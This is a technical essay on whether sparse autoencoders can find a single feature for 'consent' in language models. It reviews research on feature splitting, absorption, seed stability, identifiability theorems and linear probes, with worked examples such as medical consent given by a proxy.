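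When the points lie on a ring ($d = 2$) and the SAE uses one latent at a time ($k = 1$), an allowed error of a tenth of the ring's radius lets each latent cover points within 5.7 degrees of its direction, so the SAE needs 32 latents to go around the ring. If the allowed error is a twentieth of the radius, it needs 63. In general, halving the error doubles the bound for $d = 2$ and $k = 1$. For $d = 4$ and $k = 1$, the exponent is 3, so halving the error multiplies the bound by eight. With $d = 4$ and $k = 2$, the exponent is 1 again.

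The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing a ring with two active latents, even though SAEs often have dozens or hundreds active at once. Suppose two latents point along the axes of the plane and an activation of size $t$ lies midway between them. Each latent must fire at $t/\sqrt{2}$, so the total penalty is about $1.41\lambda t$. A third latent that points straight at the activation would reduce the penalty to $\lambda t$. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, if the activations cover the whole sphere and $\lambda$ is not too large, adding any new direction within the feature's space lowers the best achievable loss. Their proof does not cover SAEs that fix the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength.

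Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle and saw this kind of splitting. As the dictionary grew, the SAEs kept reducing their loss by giving each latent a narrower arc, until dozens of latents covered the circle. But when the size of the activations also varied, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss, and the SAEs did not divide the space this way. How far real features split may therefore depend on details of their shape that nobody has measured well.

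Michaud and colleagues also worry about how such a feature affects the rest of the dictionary. In a simulation where one common feature kept absorbing latents, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They leave open whether this happens in real SAEs. If it does, a larger dictionary could add many latents for dates and still have none for some rare form of consent.

Months are an example of this splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi found that 77 of the 65,536 latents in a published SAE for Mistral-7B fired on at least 20% of the mentions of some month and on under 1% of other text. In their own SAE, whose units are groups of eight directions that switch on together, 8 groups met the same test. Those groups contain 64 directions, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The better evidence is that two of the groups accounted for 67% of the activity, while the top 12 ordinary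 latents accounted for 28%, and that the months formed a complete ring inside the main group.

They also checked that the model uses such a group. In prompts that mention a month and then repeat the sentence up to where the month appeared, Mistral-7B gave month names a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the group's directions from the activation at the first mention cut this to 40.9%, while removing a random set of the same size had no effect.

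Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curved, low-dimensional shapes, which they call manifolds, in Llama-3.1-8B for ages, temperatures, colours, days and years. They trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer and plotted the latents' activity along each shape. Many latents tiled the shape, each firing on its own stretch. On the shape for years, some latents fired every ten years, on a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

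Overall, Bhalla and colleagues found "dilution", a messier pattern than pure tiling. A few latents that fired together could have covered each shape, but the SAEs used many more, with overlapping and partly redundant ranges. They also found that latents belonging to the same shape need not point in similar directions. Statistics on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, grouped them much better than the similarity of their decoder directions did. Using decoder similarity to look for the pieces of a consent latent could therefore miss some of them.

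None of these studies looked at consent, but consent varies by degree. People agree eagerly, reluctantly or under pressure, and they understand more or less of what they are agreeing to. If a model represents these differences as positions in a space of several dimensions, larger dictionaries would have latents for narrower regions, such as "gave in", "went along with it" and "gladly accepted". This would differ from absorption, where a general latent has gaps, and from the Einstein example, where the concept has a fixed list of parts. The number of latents for consent would depend on the error and sparsity the researcher chose.

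### SAEs designed to prevent splitting

Several groups have changed the design of the SAE to preserve general features. The Matryoshka SAE, introduced by Bussmann and colleagues in 2025, trains nested dictionaries together, and a small set of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own. A general consent latent in that set therefore has to fire on medical cases too, even if a more specific latent outside the set also covers them.

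*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Every latent beyond the first level has a parent and can fire only if that parent fires. A "medical consent" latent could not fire without its parent "consent", which rules out this form of absorption between a latent and its assigned parent. In tests on GPT-2 with about 24,000 latents, both the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption than a standard TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents. The Tree SAE also rebuilt the activations more accurately than the other two.

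A drawback of the Tree SAE is that it has many dead latents, which never fire, because its fixed structure leaves some latents under parents that are rarely active. The tree can also contain false relationships. Cao and colleagues found a latent for political words such as "Republican" that fired only when a latent for times and dates did, because the times-and-dates latent happened to be weakly active on those words. They therefore also check whether the parent's direction helps to rebuild the child's concept. Some pairs in the finished tree still fail this check, so a latent placed under "consent" would not necessarily represent a kind of consent.

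Dalili and Mahdavi use groups instead of a tree. Their SAE for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions and activates 20 groups per token. They compared it with designs that had the same total number of directions and 120 active latents. The concept families in the table are ten sets, such as weekdays, countries and colours. Prediction quality is 100% if GPT-2 predicts as well with the rebuilt activations as with the original ones. The label score is the average accuracy of the units' labels in a detection test.

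| SAE design | Absorption, first letters | Absorption, concept families | Prediction quality | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK (fixes the average number active) | 25.3% | 55.2% | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 46.4% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| Groups of six directions | 11.3% | 23.9% | 98.7% | 83.2% |

The groups roughly halve absorption, but they make predictions slightly worse and units harder to describe. With 60 active latents instead of 120, however, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption on first letters than the groups did.

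The Matryoshka result seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found that this design reduced absorption on first letters. The number of active latents may explain part of the difference, since Cao and colleagues tested 32 to 80 and the table uses 120. Dalili and Mahdavi found that with 60 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE's main latents were completely inactive slightly less often than the TopK SAE's, but its average absorption, which includes partial cases, was still higher. The two teams also used different layers of GPT-2.

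A group could hold medical, sexual and legal consent together and still distinguish them by position. But, like a topic latent, the group as a whole could be just as active for refusal as for agreement. Someone would still have to find the positions that mean consent, and Dalili and Mahdavi say that interpreting what is inside a group often takes manual inspection. Their test families are also short lists of names, such as the seven weekdays, and nobody can list all the ways people consent.

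## Is there one true set of features behind the different dictionaries?

Dictionaries of different sizes contain different latents, and this could be true for two reasons. There could be one underlying set of features that each dictionary captures only partially and with some distortion. "Consent" might then have a single counterpart that no SAE has yet isolated cleanly. Or there could be no underlying set, and the dictionaries could be alternative ways of dividing up the same activations. Dictionaries would differ either way, so the useful evidence is what they have in common. Measuring that requires a rule for when two latents count as the same feature.

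### When two latents count as the same

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures of how alike two latents are. Write $h_j(x)$ for how strongly latent $j$ fires on a text $x$, and $d_j$ for the direction it adds, which has length 1. Direction similarity is the dot product $d_j \cdot d_k$. Firing similarity compares when the two latents are active:

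$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\;E[h_k^2]}}$$

Here $E$ is the average over a collection of texts. The result is 1 if the latents always fire together in a fixed proportion, and 0 if they never fire on the same text. To compute effect similarity, one removes latent $j$'s contribution from the activation, records the change in the model's output, and does the same for latent $k$. The effect similarity is the cosine between the two sets of changes over all the texts.

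Direction similarity and firing similarity can disagree completely, even when the latents rebuild every activation exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with a short construction, adapted here to consent. Suppose the activation is $p + m$ on passages about medical consent and $p + s$ on passages about sexual consent, where $p$, $m$ and $s$ have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE could rebuild both activations with four latents that each fire at strength 1. Two fire only on the passages about medical consent, where one adds $p$ and the other adds $m$. The other two fire only on the passages about sexual consent, where one adds $p$ and the other adds $s$.

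Suppose two training runs both end with these four latents, but in a different order. A researcher takes the latent from the first run that adds $p$ on medical passages and looks for its counterpart in the second.

| Latent in the second run | Direction similarity | Firing similarity |
|---|---|---|
| adds $p$ on medical passages | 1 | 1 |
| adds $p$ on sexual passages | 1 | 0 |
| adds $m$ on medical passages | 0 | 1 |
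| adds $s$ on sexual passages | 0 | 0 |

We can't tell the top two rows apart by direction alone, or the latent for $p$ from the latent for $m$ by firing alone. The latent for $m$ represents the medical setting and has nothing to do with consent.

Effects on the output can't always decide between the dictionaries. If the later layers respond only to $p$, removing $m$ changes nothing, so the researcher can rule out $m$. If they respond equally to $p$ and $m$, removing either has the same effect, and the effect similarity is 1 although the directions are perpendicular. In both cases, removing either of the two latents that add $p$ lowers the output by the same amount, but their effect similarity is 0 because they never fire on the same passage. Effect similarity is therefore not a separate check from firing similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when the output depends linearly on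 the activation, the absolute value of the effect similarity can't exceed the firing similarity.

Nearly identical directions can also have opposite effects. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, one latent could add $u + 0.1v$ and another $u - 0.1v$, both rescaled to length 1. Their cosine is 0.98. If the later layers ignore $u$ and use only $v$, removing one latent has the opposite effect on the output from removing the other. For example, $u$ could represent the general topic of consent and $v$ the difference between consent given and consent refused. Most studies of whether dictionaries agree compare directions and accept any cosine of at least 0.7 as a match, so under their criterion these two latents would count as the same feature.

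Comparing features by direction is convenient because it requires only the SAE's weights, not texts. But to count as the counterpart of "consent", a variable had to track consent and drive behaviour appropriately, and those conditions are closer to when a feature fires and what effect it has than to its direction.

Latents from different dictionaries can also match only partially. Suvorikova and colleagues compared small SAEs trained on the language model TinyStories-1M from different random starting points. They distributed each latent's activity over the latents of the other SAE so that the total mismatch was small. One latent fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of its activity went to a single latent in the other SAE, but this made up only 54.76% of that latent's activity, so the first latent is roughly a part of the second. The shares also depended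 on the texts: in 91 of 120 tests, they differed between texts about families and texts about animals by more than chance would explain. Two consent latents could likewise match on hospital records but differ on contracts.

### Different seeds, different latents

If training found the one true set of features, changing the random seed should change only the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, with different seeds.

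Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

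The unshared latents were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 in a detection test, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. One training run might therefore produce a good latent for informed consent while another produces none. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

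Their result is evidence against treating any single SAE as a list of the true features. It is weaker evidence that no true list exists, because SAEs can disagree even when there is one. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) made artificial activations from a known dictionary of 4,096 directions and trained SAEs on them with different seeds. Matched directions in two standard TopK SAEs had an average cosine of only 0.61. One reason was that the artificial features could have negative strengths, which a TopK SAE doesn't allow. Allowing negative strengths raised the average to 0.94, and a version with a better encoder and a further change to the loss reached 0.999.

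On real activations from Pythia-160M, however, that improved version did slightly worse than the standard one, at 0.80 against 0.81, although it rebuilt the activations more accurately. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is training, which doesn't reliably reach the best solution. The result is also compatible with the real data having no true dictionary, whereas the artificial data had one by construction.

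Some of the disagreement comes from how people train SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. Among latents still in use after training on Pythia-70M, the fraction shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents died. With 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number shared rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by finding a suitable dictionary size.

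Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained SAEs to put the latents in a fixed order of importance. On artificial data, their SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for a standard SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, the early latents agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower.

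Two SAEs with the same directions may still use them differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the activations equally well but switch on different latents. To measure this in practice, they compared two standard SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 40 latents active per token. The number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in either, was 0.40, so about 23 of the 40 were the same. Two runs could therefore agree closely on a direction for consent and still disagree about which passages involve it.

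### When activations determine the dictionary

Mathematicians worked on this kind of problem long before SAEs existed. Suppose we know the dictionary and each activation is a combination of at most $m$ of its directions. Wang and colleagues give the classical condition for that combination to be unique, which is that the dictionary's spark is greater than $2m$. The spark is the smallest number of directions that can be scaled by nonzero amounts and added to give zero. If two different combinations gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give zero using at most $2m$ directions, so the spark could not be greater than $2m$.

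The three directions A, B and C, at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, sum to zero, so their spark is 3 and the condition holds only for $m = 1$. If two directions can be active at a time and strengths can be negative, A and B, each at strength 1, give the same activation as C at strength −1.

This settles the strengths when the dictionary is known. For language models, nobody knows the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most developed argument that there is nevertheless a single right one. They start from a postulate, a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every text $x$, the model's representation $f(x)$ is

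$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i = A\,z(x)$$

The $a_i$ are $M$ fixed directions of length 1, which they call atoms. The strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any text. The directions must also be distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable. For every list $v$ of $M$ numbers with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

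for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Like the spark condition, this stops two different combinations of $K$ atoms from giving the same activation, and it also stops them from coming arbitrarily close.

Suppose a rival dictionary, $f(x) = B\,u(x)$, also fits every text exactly, with $M'$ directions and at most $K'$ active at a time. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that $K'$ cannot be smaller than $K$. A rival with $M' = M$ and $K' = K$ must be the same dictionary in a different order. A rival with fewer than $M$ directions must use at least $2K$ of them on some text.

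The proof requires the strengths to be "rich", which rules out shortcuts like the one in the colours and shapes example. If blue and square always had strength 1, one "blue square" direction could replace both. But if their strengths vary independently, the activations of blue squares spread out over a plane, and no finite number of single directions covers a plane. A combined direction would leave some of those activations unexplained, so an exact dictionary needs separate directions for blue and square.

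The theorem does not rule out a rival dictionary with more than $M$ directions and $K$ or more active at a time. For example, adding a redundant direction to the true dictionary produces one. The theorem therefore identifies the only dictionary that both uses few directions and activates few at a time. It does not establish whether this economy is a reason to think that the model itself uses that dictionary.

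### How an imperfect SAE could still find atoms

Real SAEs have too few latents and don't rebuild activations exactly. The second main result in the theory, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all atoms except the $m$ most common. Then an SAE with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$, both its direction and its firing pattern, if

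$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on the number of latents or atoms. The SAE must allow the right number of active latents, and its error must be within a fixed factor of the best possible. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and rarer and rarer atoms pass the test.

The theory guarantees recovery of only a modest number of atoms. If the frequency of the atoms falls off as $1/i^2$, where $i$ is an atom's rank, the guaranteed number grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. A 32-fold increase, from 4,096 latents to 131,072, would multiply it by less than six. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theory guarantees. Still, the theory explains how seeds can disagree while a true set exists, because common atoms should turn up in every run and the remaining latents may vary.

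A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies of parent and child atoms, such as consent and medical consent. A large enough SAE should then have one latent that fires with the parent and a separate latent that fires with each child, which would undo absorption. Absorption lowers the training loss when each active latent is penalized, but the SAEs in this theory can use up to a fixed number of active latents without penalty.

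But only the firing patterns are settled in a hierarchy, and the directions are not. If the parent has direction $p$ and strength $z_p$, and the child has direction $m$ and strength $z_m$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_p\,p + z_m\,m = (z_p + \lambda z_m)\,p + z_m\,(m - \lambda p)$$

The latents on the right fire on the same texts as those on the left, but the child's direction has changed from $m$ to $m - \lambda p$. If $p$ and $m$ are at right angles, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.71 when $\lambda = 1$, which just counts as a match under the usual rule, and 0.45 when $\lambda = 2$, which is too low. Two SAEs could therefore have latents that fire on exactly the same passages about medical consent, and a comparison of directions would still count them as different features.

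### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues derived predictions from the theory and tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which people use to search and compare texts. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors.

If larger SAEs keep the latents of smaller SAEs and add new ones, many latents in a small SAE should also appear in every larger one. For the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger sizes. Peng and colleagues also retrained some of the Gemini SAEs with a different seed.

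| Latents in the Gemini SAE | Matched in a second run with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As the SAE grows, the percentage of latents matched across seeds falls, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number matched keeps rising. Paulo and Belrose took the falling percentage as a sign that SAEs diverge with scale. On the atomic theory, the rising number is what matters, because it suggests that larger SAEs recover more atoms, even though their unmatched latents increase faster. Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule, which also compares encoders, may explain part of the gap between their percentages and these.

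The result depends somewhat on how many latents may be active per text. The 4,096-latent SAEs used 32. With 128, the share matched in every larger SAE fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms common to both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of data, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that were not. Any two of these SAEs for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Its directions matched in at most 15% of cases, and usually in about 1%, so similar data alone does not explain the overlap between SAEs. Between the Gemini and Nemotron SAEs with 131,072 latents, which belong to different models, about 11,000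 latents (8%) had closely matching firing patterns.

One prediction is that lost parent features should return as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words, which Chanin and colleagues had used to study absorption. In a Gemini SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for "starts with a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the figure fell to 24%, because separate latents fired on words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" instead. With 131,072 latents, it returned to 95%, and there were still separate latents for the two-letter beginnings.

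The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones had. They think this suggests that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, gaps in a general consent latent would come from the wrong SAE settings and tell us little about the model.

Peng and colleagues also tested cities and the countries and continents they belong to. They gave the model questions such as which continent a city is in, because without the question no SAE of any size reliably detected the continent. A hospital record doesn't include a question about whether the patient consented, so an atom for consent could exist and still be inactive on many of the records that matter.

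### Stable and unstable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how much each SAE latent depends on the training seed. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest fell in between.

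When Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents, the SAE rebuilt the activations much less accurately and GPT-2 predicted the next token much worse. Removing four times as many unstable latents did far less damage. They removed more of these because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Machine-written labels mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while labels for stable latents were more likely to mention a phrase. The Gemma-2-2B latent that promoted words starting with "cons" looks more like the unstable kind, though nobody has tested whether it is.

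As a group, the unstable latents occupied a lower-dimensional region of activation space than the stable ones did. The main directions of that region in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs, so these latents were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different seeds divide up the same region in different ways.

They showed that this can happen with artificial data made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions could point anywhere in the space, and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the eighty. The directions they learned for the other twenty reappeared in other runs only about 25% of the time, though the plane itself was much more consistent across runs. If a model represented how willingly someone agreed as a position in a plane, one run might learn a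 latent for "reluctant" and another a latent for "pressured", even if both found the same plane.

In GPT-2, however, the shared region is large. By one measure, the unstable latents effectively fill 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on a region that large is weak evidence about any particular concept. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

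With longer training, the fraction of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more. In SAEs that penalise activity instead of fixing the number of active latents, under 1% of latents were unstable, although these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

A latent that recurs across training runs can still be misleading. Absorption lowers the penalty on activity whatever the seed, so every run could produce the same dictionary, in which the general consent latent does not activate on medical passages. The runs would then agree because they share a training objective, not because the model divides things up that way.

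Stability does depend on something the language model has learned, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. Seed stability therefore helps detect latents that don't reflect anything the model has learned, which Heap and colleagues found that label scores do not.

### What this means for "consent"

If the postulate holds, the uniqueness theorem guarantees that there is one efficient dictionary. Peng and colleagues point out that a reader could take so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate. Their tests support it indirectly, since the predictions could have failed. But the results might have been the same if there were a modest number of very common atoms and no definite list beyond them. In the larger SAEs, the latents that persisted were mostly those that fired most often. Consent is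 a rare topic, and most of the consent latents in the published catalogues fire on well under 1% of tokens.

The recovery principle also assumes that every combination of strengths among the active atoms is reasonably likely. Months on a ring don't meet this assumption, because the position along one axis nearly fixes the position along the other. Peng and colleagues suggest that curved shapes can arise from ordinary atoms whose strengths are correlated, and they found small groups of latents that together trace out dates and colours. But their theorem doesn't guarantee recovery in such cases, and reluctant, pressured and willing consent may be one of them.

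It also matters that the tests used embedding models, which summarise a finished passage in one vector. A chat model has an activation for every token at every layer, and it uses them to choose what to write next. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations of this kind next. In GPT-2, many directions recur when the seed changes, but all 96 SAEs had the same size, so these results can't show whether latents persist as the dictionary grows.

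A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in the Gemini model's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so two latents that each have that cosine with a third can be at right angles to each other. A latent in a 4,096-latent SAE could therefore match one latent in the 8,192-latent SAE and a quite different one in the largest SAE, and still count as persistent.

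One of the small Gemini SAEs shows how this could happen. Peng and colleagues found a latent in it that responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate latents for these. They call such mixtures molecules and expect them to break up into atoms as SAEs grow, if the number of active latents is right. A mixture of a few atoms can still have a cosine above 0.7 with one of those atoms.

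Value concepts are especially likely to form mixtures because they rarely appear alone. The recovery principle requires that, for every pair of atoms, one is inactive with probability at least $\rho$ when the other is active. Nelson and colleagues need a similar assumption to prove that SAEs can agree across seeds. If two atoms always appear together, no SAE can separate them, and the guarantee weakens as they get closer to that point. In Peng and colleagues' proof, $C$ grows at least in proportion to $1/\rho$. If talk of consent came with talk of paperwork 95% of the time, $\rho$ could be at most 0.05, and an atom would have to be at least ten times as common to be sure of recovery as it would if $\rho$ were 0.5.

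Suppose that, for the hospital records, the model has separate atoms for consent and signed forms, at right angles to each other, and a small SAE merges them into one direction halfway between. That direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each atom, so it would count as a match for either a consent latent or a signature latent in a larger SAE. A high rate of persistence therefore could not show which of the two the small SAE had found.

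How often atoms appear together depends on the texts, which researchers choose. They could train an SAE on records in which consent and signatures often occur separately, with many patients who agreed aloud and never signed, and many who signed while sedated. If the language model represents consent and signatures separately, the SAE should then recover them more easily as two directions. If the SAE still learned one direction for both, that would be some evidence that the model itself does not separate them.

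## Is a value concept a single direction, a subspace or a combination of simpler features?

Even if SAEs of different sizes and seeds someday produced the same list of directions, consent could be missing from it, because a model can represent a concept without its own direction. A model could represent consent in three main ways.

Consent could be a single direction. The model's activation $x$ would then have a dot product with some vector $v$ that is above a threshold $t$ when a passage describes consent and below it otherwise, whether the case is medical, sexual or legal. The best evidence would be that different sets of examples give nearly the same direction, and that no probe can detect consent in the activations once researchers remove that direction.

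A model could represent consent in a subspace of several dimensions, where the meaning depends on position, as it does when the months are arranged in a ring. Any few directions span a subspace, so we need a reason to treat a particular subspace as a single feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent of one another or never occur together. A plane in which willing, reluctant and pressured agreement shade into each other might be irreducible in this sense.

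Consent could also be a combination of simpler features, such as whether a patient is competent to decide and whether they agreed. Each feature would have its own direction, vary separately from the others and be useful to the model for other purposes. Reading consent from the activations would then require a rule that combines them. A model could also represent these features separately at one layer and combine them into a single direction at a later one.

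### Directions from two averages

The most common way to find a direction for a value concept is to subtract one average from another. Researchers collect a set $P$ of passages that involve the concept and a set $N$ that do not, record one activation $x_i$ per passage at some layer, often at the last token, and compute

$$\delta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} x_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} x_j, \qquad v = \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

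The result $v$ is the difference-of-means direction. It requires no training, but it includes everything that differs between the two sets on average. If all the consent passages come from hospitals and none of the others do, $v$ partly represents hospitals.

A probe treats such differences another way, by also accounting for the variance within each set. Suppose one number in the activation tracks consent and another tracks talk of paperwork. The averages of the two sets differ by 1 on the consent number and by 2 on the paperwork number. Within each set, the two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.25 for consent and 4 for paperwork. The difference of means is (1, 2), which gives more weight to paperwork. The direction that best separates the sets divides each difference by its variance, which gives (4, 0.5) and puts far more weight on consent. The cosine between the two directions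 is only 0.55.

AUROC measures how well a direction separates two sets of passages. It is the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC here is 0.81 for the difference of means and 0.94 for the adjusted direction.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found the same pattern in real activations. The study tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a series of directions that ran from the adjusted one to the plain difference of means. The best direction for detection had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked better at the other end of the series. For truthfulness, when the strength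 was set so that both directions disturbed unrelated text equally, the best detector shifted the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

This is compatible with the single-direction view, because one concept can have a best direction for reading and another for writing. The difference of means describes how activations move when the concept is present. The probe's weights are chosen to detect that movement, so they have to discount noisy numbers. In the example, multiplying each of the probe's weights by the matching variance turns (4, 0.5) back into (1, 2), and Sadeghi and Becker give the general form of this relation. But the uniqueness claim requires one variable both to track consent and to drive behaviour, and for truthfulness no direction in the series was best at both.

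### Consent by proxy

Suppose a medical procedure has consent if a competent patient or an authorised proxy agrees. Also suppose a layer of the model represents four simpler facts, each as 1 or 0: whether the patient is competent, whether the patient agrees, whether a proxy is authorised to decide for the patient, and whether the proxy agrees.

| Case | Patient competent | Patient agrees | Second person authorised | Second person agrees | Consent |
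|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competent patient agrees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| An authorised proxy agrees for an incompetent patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| A competent patient refuses and an unauthorised friend agrees | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| An incompetent patient nods and the authorised proxy refuses | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Adding the two "yes" rows gives (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding the two "no" rows gives (1, 1, 1, 1) as well.

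Suppose that some set of weights and a threshold $t$ gave the right answer in all four cases. Both "yes" rows would score above $t$, so their scores would add up to more than $2t$. Both "no" rows would score at most $t$, so their scores would add up to at most $2t$. But the two "yes" rows have the same sum as the two "no" rows, so their weighted scores must also have the same sum, and therefore no such weights and threshold exist.

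A threshold function is a yes-or-no function that a weighted sum and a threshold can reproduce. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) states the general theorem that a function is of this kind exactly when no list of "yes" cases has the same sum as an equally long list of "no" cases. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) points out that a function is ruled out if even two "yes" cases have the same sum as two "no" cases.

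The argument also applies to activations. If the activation is the sum of one direction for each fact that holds, its dot product with any vector is a weighted sum of the four facts, so no direction can separate the cases, however many dimensions the model has. A stricter rule, under which the proxy counts only if the patient is incompetent, gives the same four answers and so has the same problem.

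The network can solve the problem by computing something new. Write $c$ and $g$ for the patient's competence and agreement, and $a$ and $s$ for the second person's authority and agreement. A later layer could compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c + g - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + s - 1)$$

Suppose a layer computes $h_1$, which is 1 only if a competent patient agrees, and $h_2$, which is 1 only if an authorised proxy agrees. If the layer adds $h_1 + h_2$ to the activation along a new direction, consent has a single direction from that layer on. Otherwise, consent stays distributed over four facts (whether the patient is competent, whether the patient agrees, whether the proxy is authorised and whether the proxy agrees), and any later computation that depends on consent has to combine them again.

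A subspace can do what a direction cannot, given a suitable rule for reading it. If the directions for the four facts have length 1 and are at right angles, take the plane spanned by the direction halfway between $c$ and $g$ and the direction halfway between $a$ and $s$. The squared length of the activation's projection onto that plane is

$$\frac{(c+g)^2 + (a+s)^2}{2}$$

This is 2 in both "yes" cases and 1 in both "no" cases. Over all sixteen combinations of the four facts, it is at least 2 when there is consent and at most 1 when there is not. If the facts vary independently, the plane is still reducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues, so it is a combination of simpler features.

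A probe could still do well on such a layer. If the sixteen combinations are equally common, a difference-of-means probe weights all four facts equally and classifies at most fourteen correctly. Weights of 5, 5, 3 and 3 with a threshold of 9 classify fifteen correctly. They misclassify only the case of an incompetent patient whose proxy agrees, which few hospital records describe. A probe with 99% accuracy on real records could therefore be wrong every time a proxy alone gives consent.

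### What a successful probe shows

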